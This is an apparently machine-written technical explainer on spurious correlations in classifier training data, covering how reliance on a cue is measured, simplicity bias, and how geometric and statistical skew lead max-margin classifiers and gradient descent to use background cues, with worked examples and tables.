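# Spurious correlations and geometric skew in training data, and what models learn as invariant

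## Invariant features, spurious features and how reliance is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a relation between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. It can learn to rely on a spurious correlation, and its accuracy then falls when the correlation changes. This happens even when the input also contains a property that always determines the answer, a case that is harder to explain.

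The standard example is telling cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels stand on sand; in the test photographs, the backgrounds are swapped. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment in which a network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", then fails on easy pictures of cows on beaches. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a similar failure on real photographs of cows, using a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but for a cow at the seaside it returned "water" and "beach" among its top five tags, and no animal.

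### The basic terms

A feature is any property of the input that a classifier could use, and an environment is a data source or condition with its own distribution, such as photographs from one country. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label stays the same in every environment considered. The background is a spurious feature, or cue, because it accompanies the label in training but can stop doing so. Other papers call invariant features "core" or "stable", and call a spurious feature a "shortcut" when a model relies on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, identify several research communities that study this same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members.

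Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier benchmark in separating two kinds. In diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, but the process generating the data stays the same. In correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses, as in the case of cows on sand.

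Cows on grass and camels on sand form the majority group, in which the cue agrees with the label. Cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority group. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all these examples, regardless of where each came from.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results into a score, whose sign is its prediction. The margin is the label times the score, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. For example, a classifier might separate cows, labeled +1, from camels, labeled −1. Its shape feature is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and its background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With weight 2 on shape and 1 on background, a cow on grass scores 2 + 1 = 3 and a cow on sand scores 2 − 1 = 1. The margin is 3 throughout the majority group and 1 throughout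 the minority group.

The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm (the square root of the summed squares of the weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The weights 2 and 1 meet this requirement with a norm of about 2.24, but the weights 1 and 0 meet it with a norm of 1. The max-margin classifier matters because gradient descent on the usual losses moves towards it if a linear model can separate the two classes and training goes on long enough.

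### Invariant relative to what?

A feature is invariant only relative to a specified set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. This difference shows that the background is a spurious feature. If the proportion were 90% in both countries, and the camels' backgrounds and the ratio of cows to camels also matched, the background would look just as stable as the animals' shape.

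Their formal definition is relative to a set of environments. A representation of the input yields an invariant predictor across that set if a single classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that the expected label, given the representation, is the same in each environment. A model may also be used in environments outside the training set, so a cue can satisfy the definition across the training environments but violate it across the full set. Such a cue is called a pseudo-invariant feature. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to find representations that satisfy the definition, but it can compare only the training environments.

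Whether a feature is invariant is separate from whether a model treats it as invariant. A classifier that puts a fixed weight on the background acts as though grass will always go with cows, whether or not it does. Shape is invariant even if no model uses it. Data from more environments can correct a mistake about whether a feature is invariant, but finding out how a model treats the feature requires testing the model. Confusingly, papers also call a model "invariant to" a feature when its output does not change with that feature. In this sense, a model invariant to shape ignores the invariant feature.

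### Measuring reliance

Different tests of reliance can give conflicting results for the same classifier. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for four pairs of weights in the coding above. It assumes that 90% of ordinary examples belong to the majority group and that the two animals are equally common.

| Weight on shape, on background | Ordinary test | Correlation fully flipped | Background randomised | Background set to zero | Worst group |
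|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2, 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 2 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 50 (a guess) | 0 |

Accuracy depends only on a classifier's decisions, so no test in the table distinguishes the first classifier, which ignores the background, from the second, which uses it a little. Deleting the background is the only test that distinguishes a classifier that has learned shape but follows the background when the two conflict from one that has learned nothing about shape.

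Flipping the correlation is the harshest of these tests. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50% on a two-class task, so a score clearly below that indicates that the model's predictions follow a feature that now points to the wrong class.

Randomising a feature breaks its link with the label without reversing it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace a feature's value in each test example with one drawn independently of the label. If accuracy drops to 50%, the model depends on that feature. If randomising all the other features instead changes neither the accuracy nor the model's scores, the model depends on that feature alone.

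With real images, the procedure needs a control for the traces that editing leaves. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They compared backgrounds from a random class with backgrounds from a different image of the same class, so that editing traces affected both sides equally. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the background came from a random class, and models trained only on the nine-class images lost 13 to 22. Models trained on backgrounds with the object removed reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds carry information about the label, while the pasting experiment tests whether a model trained on whole images uses that information.

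Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a record of which examples carry the cue, but no edited images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed one group for each combination of label and spurious feature and reported accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Under ERM, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, with the person's gender as the cue, and the corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, with the presence of words such as "never" as the cue, and the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.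 *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 57.3%, for ordinary training.

A low worst-group score does not by itself show that a model relies on a spurious cue, because the model may instead have learned the invariant feature poorly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to split worst-group error into a part that grows with use of the cue and a part that shrinks as the model learns the invariant feature better. Some groups are also harder than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports gaps between groups in balanced data with no obvious shortcut.

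Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, proposed a statistic to address this worry. They trained one model by ERM and another with extra weight on the small groups, which discourages use of the cue, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihoods that the two models assigned to the worst group's true labels. The value is positive when discouraging the cue helped. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI, so the 17-point gap on MultiNLI is, by itself, poor evidence that negation words cause the errors.

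For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) uses examples in which a cue is present but the true label contradicts it. It measures how often the model predicts the label that usually goes with the cue, then compares that rate with the rate on examples without the cue. Because the test looks for errors in the direction of the cue, it helps distinguish reliance on the cue from general difficulty, which would raise errors of every kind.

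In a linear model, reliance on the cue can be measured without a test set by reading the cue's weight. This reveals the reliance of the second classifier in the table, which every accuracy measure missed. The weight has to be judged relative to the other weights and the size of the cue's values, because multiplying all the weights by ten changes no prediction, and a cue with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tracks the cue's weight through training divided by the norm of all the weights, since the norm keeps growing.

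Deep networks have no single weight that shows how much they rely on a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) feed the network a grid of artificial inputs covering all combinations of the two features and measure how closely its decisions track each one. They then subtract the reliance that the best possible classifier would show on the same data, because some reliance on a feature can be optimal.

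### First explanation: the invariant feature is noisy

Relying on the cue is optimal when the invariant feature leaves some doubt about the label and the cue removes part of it. Suppose the invariant feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the cue equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by the inverse of its variance, so the cue gets a quarter of the weight of the invariant feature. (Nagarajan and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix, which prints the standard deviation where the variance belongs.) Using the invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy, and adding the cue raises it to 86.8%. If the cue's relation to the label then reverses, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 74.9%, even though it was the best predictor for the data it was trained on.

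The effect can be much larger. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause produces an outcome with noise of variance σ², and the outcome produces a second variable with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of the outcome puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the second variable. When σ² = 10, these weights are about 0.09 and 0.91, even though only the cause has a stable relation to the outcome.

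This explanation doesn't apply when there is no noise. In many of the tasks where models fail, people would say that the invariant feature fully determines the label, as hair colour determines whether someone is blond. In such tasks, the cue adds no information once the invariant feature is known, so the best predictor for the training distribution ignores the cue and is also the best predictor at test time (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*).

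### Second explanation: the cue is simpler

Many predictors can fit the training data perfectly, and training may favour the simple ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side and all the negatives on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along its axis.

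They built a dataset with one feature of the simple kind and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. The trained networks used only the simple one. Randomising it made the networks no better than chance at ranking positive examples above negative ones, while randomising all the five-band features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was removed. Networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

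A further experiment made the simple feature less predictive, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features, with seven bands, still allowed 100%. Despite this, the networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. Their reliance on it therefore lowered accuracy even on test data from the training distribution.

These datasets were constructed, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that background is simpler than shape by that count. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined simplicity bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. It notes that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. Simplicity bias can explain reliance on a spurious feature only if the invariant feature is the more complex of the two.

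### The case neither explanation covers

Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks they call easy to learn, in which the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and can be read with a single linear boundary, while the spurious cue agrees with the label only most of the time. The simplest such task, the cow and camel data as coded above, seems to show that a classifier should not rely on the cue. Let *w* be the weight on shape and *v* the weight on background. A margin of at least 1 requires *w* + *v* ≥ 1 on the majority group and *w* − *v* ≥ 1 on the minority group. Adding the two gives *w* ≥ 1, so the smallest-norm solution is *w* = 1, *v* = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background however rare the minority group is, provided that all four combinations of animal and background occur.

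A max-margin classifier can fail when the invariant feature is richer, even if nothing else about the task changes. Nagarajan and colleagues split images of handwritten digits into two classes, the first five digits and the last five. They converted each image into a list of numbers long enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly, then appended a cue with two possible values. In training, they raised the cue's agreement with the label in steps from 50% to 100%. At test time, the cue always disagreed with the label. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the training correlation rose.

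Puli and colleagues found the same in an even simpler task. Each input had 300 numbers: the label itself, a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the cue agreed only 10% of the time. They had made the cue ten times as large as the label feature, which raises its availability, the ease with which a model can extract it. The result therefore reflects the cue's size as well as its correlation with the label.

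In both the four-point data and the digits, the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and is linear, and the same rule selects the weights. The two datasets differ in the weight norm needed to fit them using the invariant feature alone. With the digits, fitting the whole training set this way takes a much larger norm than fitting only the few minority examples. Nagarajan and colleagues named this gap geometric skew.

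## How geometric skew makes a classifier use a spurious feature

To show that a classifier uses a cue it doesn't need, researchers have to study tasks with no simpler reason for using that cue. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore define their easy-to-learn tasks by five constraints. The goal in these tasks is to minimize a classifier's highest error across all the environments considered. They call the features used by the classifier that achieves this invariant, and the rest of the input spurious.

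### The five constraints

Each constraint removes one way in which ordinary training can fail.

1. The invariant features determine the label perfectly in every environment. Without this, the cue can carry information that the invariant features lack, as in the noisy examples above.
2. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise a classifier can fail on the invariant feature itself. Suppose the true boundary lies at −0.5, but all the training examples sit at ±2 or ±3. The max-margin classifier then puts its boundary at 0. If the test examples lie at −0.4 (positive) and −0.6 (negative), it gets every positive one wrong.
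3. Within each class, the cue is independent of the invariant features. Among pictures of camels, for instance, the background gives no hint of the camel's exact shape. Without this constraint, the two features can form a pattern together that is neater than either alone. If they always add up to +1 in one class and −1 in the other, the max-margin classifier can weight them equally, although the invariant feature would have been enough.
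4. The cue is a single number that takes only two values in training, +B and −B. This excludes large collections of weak cues. A thousand independent cues that each agree with the label 60% of the time have a sum that almost never points to the wrong class, so no minority group remains to contradict them.
5. The input lists the invariant features and the cue as separate coordinates, or is a rotation of such a list. Suppose instead that the first coordinate is the label and the second is the label plus a cue of ±0.5. The second coordinate always has the correct sign, and the max-margin classifier gives it a weight of 0.4, against 0.8 for the first. If the cue drops to −4 at test time, a positive example scores −0.4.

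Nagarajan and colleagues concede that the second constraint may look unrealistic, since the kinds of cows and camels could vary between environments. But dropping it would only make failure easier to produce. All five constraints make the classifier's task easier, so a failure despite them needs a separate explanation.

### Why the four-point data cannot show the failure

The cow and camel data have four distinct points and meet all five constraints, yet the max-margin classifier for these data ignores the background. This remains true if the background takes the values +B and −B, for any B.

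The correlation has no effect below 100% because the max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, not on how many lie there. One cow on sand constrains the classifier as much as a thousand would. At exactly 100%, no minority points remain, and the weights jump to 1/(1 + B²) on the shape and B/(1 + B²) on the background, which are equal when B = 1.

The decline on the handwritten digits was gradual, with no such jump. Something about the digits must therefore make the size of the minority group matter, even though the max-margin rule doesn't depend directly on the number of examples.

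### The norm grows with the sample

The explanation still needs to account for how the invariant features of real data separate the classes. The norm of a max-margin classifier is 1 divided by the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, so a larger norm means a narrower gap between the classes. Adding examples can narrow this gap but never widen it. In the four-point data, the gap stays the same once each class has one example, because all cows are equally far from the boundary.

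In image data, the margin between the classes keeps shrinking as the training set grows. Nagarajan and colleagues turned the 784 pixel values of each digit into 50,000 features by multiplying them by a random matrix and setting negative results to zero. They then fitted max-margin classifiers to training sets of increasing size, with no spurious feature in the images. The norm of the classifier's weights, which is larger when the margin is smaller, grew with the number of images, both for the digits and for two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

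They took this growth as given, but suggested in a footnote that it happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, which would lie closer to the boundary.

The growth makes a small minority group cheap to fit. Let w_all be the smallest weights on the invariant features that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the smallest that do so for the minority group alone. The ratio of their norms is

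k = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖.

The value of k cannot exceed 1, because weights that fit all the examples also fit the minority. The skew is larger when k is smaller. In the four-point data k = 1, so there is no geometric skew.

### The bounds on the cue's weight

A linear classifier can fit such data using the invariant features alone, with norm ‖w_all‖. It can also rely mostly on the cue for the majority group and use the invariant features mainly for the minority, which the cue would otherwise misclassify. When k is small, the second solution has the smaller total norm, so the max-margin rule selects it.

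Nagarajan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. In its informal version, with B = 1, the max-margin classifier's weight *v* on the cue satisfies

1 − 2√k ≤ *v* ≤ 1/k − 1.

As the training correlation approaches 100%, the minority group shrinks, k falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises towards 1. As the correlation approaches 50%, the two groups become similar in size, k rises towards 1 and the upper bound falls towards 0. This explains the gradual decline on the digits.

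The proof of the lower bound constructs a classifier that uses the cue and bounds the max-margin classifier's norm by the norm of this one. It starts from invariant weights that give the minority a margin of at least 1 and put no majority example on the wrong side of the boundary. (The second requirement can make these weights larger than w_min, but in the digit and CIFAR-10 measurements the two norms were about the same.) It then doubles these weights and gives the cue a weight of 1/B. The invariant features now contribute at least 2 on a minority example, where the cue subtracts 1, and at least 0 on a majority example, where the cue adds 1, so every example has a margin of at least 1. The norm of this classifier is √(4‖w_min‖² + 1/B²), and the max-margin classifier's norm can be no larger because it is the smallest possible.

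Now consider how much the invariant features must contribute in the max-margin classifier. The cue adds at most B*v* to any margin. The invariant features must supply the remaining 1 − B*v* on every example, which takes a norm of at least (1 − B*v*)‖w_all‖. Combining the two statements gives

B*v* ≥ 1 − 2√(k² + c²), where c = 1/(2B‖w_all‖).

Applying the same comparison to the majority group alone shows that *v* is positive, not just large in magnitude. This requires that fitting the minority take less than roughly half the norm needed to fit the majority.

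The ratio k is squared in this result but not in the informal theorem or the full statement in the appendix. Since k is at most 1, the full statement is still true but weaker than what its proof establishes. The informal theorem also omits c, which is small when the cue or ‖w_all‖ is large.

The upper bound has a shorter proof. The cue lowers the margin on one of the two groups, so the invariant features must supply a margin of 1 + B|*v*| on that group. If fitting the minority takes a smaller norm than fitting the majority, this requires a norm of at least (1 + B|*v*|)‖w_min‖. The total norm cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, because w_all fits all the data, so B|*v*| is at most 1/k − 1.

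The next table gives the bounds on B*v* for several values of k, with c treated as negligible. A dash means the lower bound is negative and so gives no information.

| k | Lower bound as printed | Lower bound from the proof | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.5 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0.11 |

Reversing the cue on a majority example lowers its margin by 2B*v*, so an example whose margin was exactly 1 is misclassified if B*v* is above 0.5. The proof guarantees this whenever k is below about 0.25, but the printed bound guarantees it only when k is below about 0.06.

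The theorem bounds the cue's weight, not the test accuracy. Examples with large margins are still classified correctly when the cue is reversed, so the loss of accuracy depends on how many examples lie close to the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues did not try to make the bounds numerically tight.

### A worked example

An example with two features shows the mechanism. In each pair, the first number is the invariant feature and the second is the spurious cue. The majority points are at (y, 2y) and the minority points are at (5y, −2y), where y is the label. In the positive class, these are (1, 2) and (5, −2).

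The invariant feature alone separates the classes, but it needs a weight of 1 because the majority points have an invariant value of only 1. Separating only the minority points would need a weight of 0.2, so k = 0.2.

The max-margin solution puts weight 1/3 on each feature. A majority point then has margin 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and a minority point has margin 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. The weight vector has norm 0.47, less than half the norm required when using the invariant feature alone. But the classifier mislabels a positive test point at (1, −2), which scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. This point combines a shape value typical of the majority with a reversed cue, a combination absent from the training data.

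The cue's contribution to a majority margin, B*v*, is 0.67 here. The theorem's proof bounds it between 0.36 and 2, while the lower bound as printed gives only 0.

Moving the minority points changes the solution. The table gives their position in the positive class; the negative class mirrors it.

| Minority point | k | Weight on invariant feature | Weight on cue | Score of test point (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
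| (1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (3, −2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (5, −2) | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| (9, −2) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The first row is the four-point dataset with B = 2, where the weight on the cue is zero. In later rows, the minority points become easier to classify by their invariant feature, so they constrain the weight on the cue less. From (9, −2) onwards, the weights are the same as if the training set had no minority group.

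The classifier relies less on a smaller cue, because a small cue needs a large weight to have much effect and the max-margin rule penalises large weights. If the cue in the main example takes the values ±0.5 instead of ±2, the weights become 0.8 and 0.4, and the cue contributes only 0.2 to a majority margin. The classifier then gets the corresponding test point, (1, −0.5), right.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, express this penalty in general form by writing the squared norm of the classifier's weights as a sum over the directions in which the data vary. Each term is the variance that a direction contributes to the classifier's scores, divided by the variance of the data along that direction. A cue ten times as large can therefore have the same effect on the scores while adding a hundredth as much to the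 squared norm.

### From the example to a random sample

The worked example deliberately exaggerates an effect that arises by chance in small samples. If it described a whole population, it would break the third constraint, because the invariant feature is clearer whenever the cue is wrong. The theorem still applies, because its proof depends only on the training set and not on how the examples were generated.

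To satisfy the third constraint, let the invariant feature vary uniformly between 1 and 5 in the positive class, independently of the cue, and let the negative class mirror the positive one. The least clear positive example will have a value very close to 1 among thousands of majority examples, but 1.8 on average among four minority examples. With a minority point at (1.8, −2), the cue would contribute about 0.29 to a majority margin. The invariant feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the skew arises only because the minority group has fewer examples.

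This skew fades quickly as the minority grows. With 99 minority examples in the class, the value of the least clear one averages 1.04, and the cue's contribution falls to about 0.02. This happens because no example can have a value below 1, so even a moderate sample comes close to the worst case. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a toy model, where the minority group's margin on the invariant feature shrinks as the sample grows but levels off at its true value of 0.1. The cue still gets some weight if training stops after a finite time, because of a separate mechanism called statistical skew.

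Geometric skew persists in large samples only if additional examples keep falling closer to the boundary. Whether they do depends on the tails of the distribution, which describe how often extreme values occur.

### Tails and group size

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, analysed this with extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. They mainly wanted to explain why discarding majority examples can help the minority group. They also say their work fills a gap left by Nagarajan and colleagues, who derived a lower bound on the cue's weight but did not specify which distributions make it positive.

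Suppose two classes, one with 10,000 examples and the other with 100, lie on a line. The max-margin boundary is halfway between the two closest examples from opposite classes. If each class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the example nearest the other class is on average about 3.9 standard deviations from its class mean in the larger class, and about 2.5 in the smaller. This difference moves the boundary about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class. If both classes instead follow uniform distributions of width 1, the boundary moves by only about 0.005, because no example can fall outside its distribution's fixed range.

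When the classes have equal sizes but the groups within them do not, the boundary turns instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues give all four combinations of label and cue the same round distribution, centred on different points. The centres of the two groups within a class lie 2‖ψ‖ apart, where ‖ψ‖ is the size of the cue. Each group can be pictured as a disc that just covers its examples. The majority disc is larger because it contains more examples. If its radius exceeds that of the minority disc by at least 2‖ψ‖, the minority disc lies entirely inside it. The minority examples then do not affect the outline of the class, so the max-margin classifier is the same as it would be without them.

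This is essentially the condition in their theorem for distributions whose tails spread out as the sample grows. When it holds, the max-margin classifier converges to what they call the spurious classifier, which would be ideal if the minority group did not exist. If the difference in reach becomes negligible compared with the size of the cue, as with uniform distributions, the classifier converges to one that uses only the invariant feature. Further theorems extend both results to inputs with many dimensions.

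The paper's abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails", but the paper classifies normal distributions as light-tailed. Its theorems distinguish distributions with unlimited tails, such as the normal and the exponential, from distributions with a fixed maximum. They don't cover distributions that are heavy-tailed in the technical sense, such as the Pareto.

The answer is also partial because the effect it proves is limited in size. In two dimensions, the furthest of 10,000 normal draws lies about 4.3 standard deviations from the centre, and the furthest of 100 about 3.0. The condition then requires the size of the cue to be below about 0.6 standard deviations. In the paper's example with normal distributions, the condition also means that, at the centre of a majority group, the cue contributes at most a sixth as much to the spurious classifier's score as the invariant feature does. The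 theorem therefore proves that an unequal sample turns the boundary, but the turn is modest in that example. The theorem cannot by itself explain a classifier that follows the cue on most examples.

The setting differs from an easy-to-learn task in two further ways. First, Chaudhuri and colleagues let the classes move further apart as the sample grows, which keeps the training set separable. A normally distributed invariant feature never determines the label perfectly, because some examples of each class eventually fall on the wrong side. Second, their spurious cue varies continuously instead of taking just two values.

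Chaudhuri and colleagues' evidence from real images is suggestive. They fine-tuned a network on Waterbirds and on CelebA, then reduced its last layer of 2,048 features to the four directions along which the data vary most. A linear classifier on these four directions reached a worst-group accuracy of 66% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA, close to the full network's 63% and 36%. The failure therefore persists with only a few dimensions, the setting where their theory fits best. They also plotted how each group was distributed along these directions and concluded that the groups were long-tailed because they didn't look uniform. This test is weak, because a distribution can differ from a uniform one and still have a fixed maximum. They conclude only that the effect might contribute.

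### What depends on separability

The ratio k is defined only if the invariant features can separate the whole training set, because otherwise no weights qualify as w_all and the bounds have no meaning. The perfect invariant feature in the first constraint guarantees this separation if the classifier can compute that feature linearly. Enough random features can also make the training set separable, because a linear classifier with more features than examples can usually fit any labels.

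Chaudhuri and colleagues also assume that a linear classifier can separate the training data. When none can, training on the usual logistic loss converges to finite weights that depend on every example. The number of examples in each group then affects the classifier directly, not only through the few examples nearest the boundary.

The preference for large cues is less fragile. Holstege and colleagues derive it for the max-margin classifier on separable data and for logistic regression with a fixed penalty on the squared norm. The second derivation gives the same sum of divided variances and does not require the classes to be separable.

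*Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that methods that fit every training example may be unable to learn an invariant classifier from the sample, even when one exists that also fits every example. In a simulation, the paper finds such a classifier by removing the spurious feature from the data before training. With enough dimensions, this classifier fits the whole training set and stays accurate when the spurious feature changes.

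Puli and colleagues prove a related result for an invariant feature that equals the label. Under their conditions, the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the invariant feature, even when there are fewer features than examples. In the four-point data, an invariant feature equal to the label was enough to keep the cue's weight at zero, but Puli and colleagues' data also includes noise features. In a closely related simulation, Holstege and colleagues describe the classifier using the cue for most examples and the noise to fit those that the cue gets wrong. The proof of Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem allows for this because it doesn't depend on what the features other than the cue represent. Noise can let the classifier fit a small minority group with a small weight norm, just as unusually clear examples can.

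In Puli and colleagues' setting, predicting from the invariant feature alone gives every example the same margin. They prove that when this setting has fewer features than examples, classifiers with equal margins depend only on that feature. In the worked example above, however, the classifier with equal margins uses the cue, while the invariant feature alone gives margins of 1 and 5. Equal margins therefore indicate invariance only when the invariant feature is equally clear in all examples.

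### What depends on linearity

The proof of the bounds uses the fact that a linear score is the sum of the cue's contribution and that of the invariant features. The proof also requires features that stay fixed during training. The random features of the digits do stay fixed, even though they are computed from the pixels with a nonlinear step. The theorem does not cover a neural network, because its features change as it trains.

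Nagarajan and colleagues looked for a counterpart in neural networks to the growing norm. Because a network's margin has no equally clear definition, they measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values by the time the network fitted the training set. This distance grew with the number of examples for a fully connected network trained on the digits. For a ResNet, a standard type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, the distance also kept growing with the number of examples when the learning rate was fixed, but it levelled off when the rate decreased during training. They attribute the levelling off to the falling rate. Some fixed-rate runs stopped improving at 99% training accuracy, and for these they recorded the distance at the end of training.

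This supports the premise that larger samples are harder to fit, but the norm in the theorem is not distance from the starting point. The paper therefore extends the argument to networks only informally, including in its experiments with altered photographs.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result directly for a nonlinear network, which has one hidden layer and trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. This is the exclusive or (XOR) rule, which no linear classifier can compute. The third number is the cue, and it agrees with the label except in a small share of examples.

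The network learns the cue first, and its weight on the cue grows exponentially. Once the majority examples have large margins, they produce only a weak training signal, so the network still learns little of the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority as *d* grows. This happens with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the XOR rule without the cue.

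The result is not restricted to linear models, but it does not extend geometric skew to networks. The network always trains on new examples, so it never has to fit a fixed sample in which the minority lies far from the boundary. It relies on the cue because the cue is simpler than the XOR rule and matches the label in most examples. The main theorem requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule too, without forgetting the cue.

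## How slow training and memorised exceptions add to the reliance

A classifier can rely on the cue even when its training data has no geometric skew. Gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier very slowly, so a model trained for a finite time still relies partly on the cue it picked up early. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second source of reliance statistical skew, because it depends on how many examples each group contains and not on where they lie.

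### What the first step adds

The four-point cow and camel data show this effect in isolation because the max-margin classifier for these data ignores the background. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights to lower the average loss. Nagarajan and colleagues mainly analyse the exponential loss, which is *e* raised to minus the margin. The more common logistic loss behaves similarly when the margins are large.

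All the weights start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step. Each majority example pushes the cue's weight up by B, the size of the cue, and each minority example pushes it down by B. If p is the majority's share of the data, the average push is

pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B.

At p = 0.9, the weight on the background increases by 0.8B times the learning rate, and the weight on the shape increases by 1 times the learning rate. With B = 1, the classifier therefore starts out with 80% as much weight on the background as on the shape.

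Later steps correct this slowly, because the loss flattens as the margins grow. For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training equations exactly. With *w* the weight on shape, *v* the weight on background and t the training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), the solution is

*w* + *v* = ln(1 + 2pt) and *w* − *v* = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

These two sums are the margins of the majority and minority examples. In this solution the cue's weight *v* never shrinks, although Nagarajan and colleagues describe the later steps as slowly getting rid of its early weight. It rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.10 at p = 0.9. At that value, the minority examples' higher loss makes up for their smaller number, so the two groups' gradients on *v* cancel. Reliance on the cue falls only relative to *w*, which keeps growing roughly as ln t. The ratio *v*/*w* therefore shrinks roughly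 as 1/ln t, and halving it means squaring the training time, since ln(t²) = 2 ln t.

The table gives this ratio for three strengths of correlation.

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first step | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

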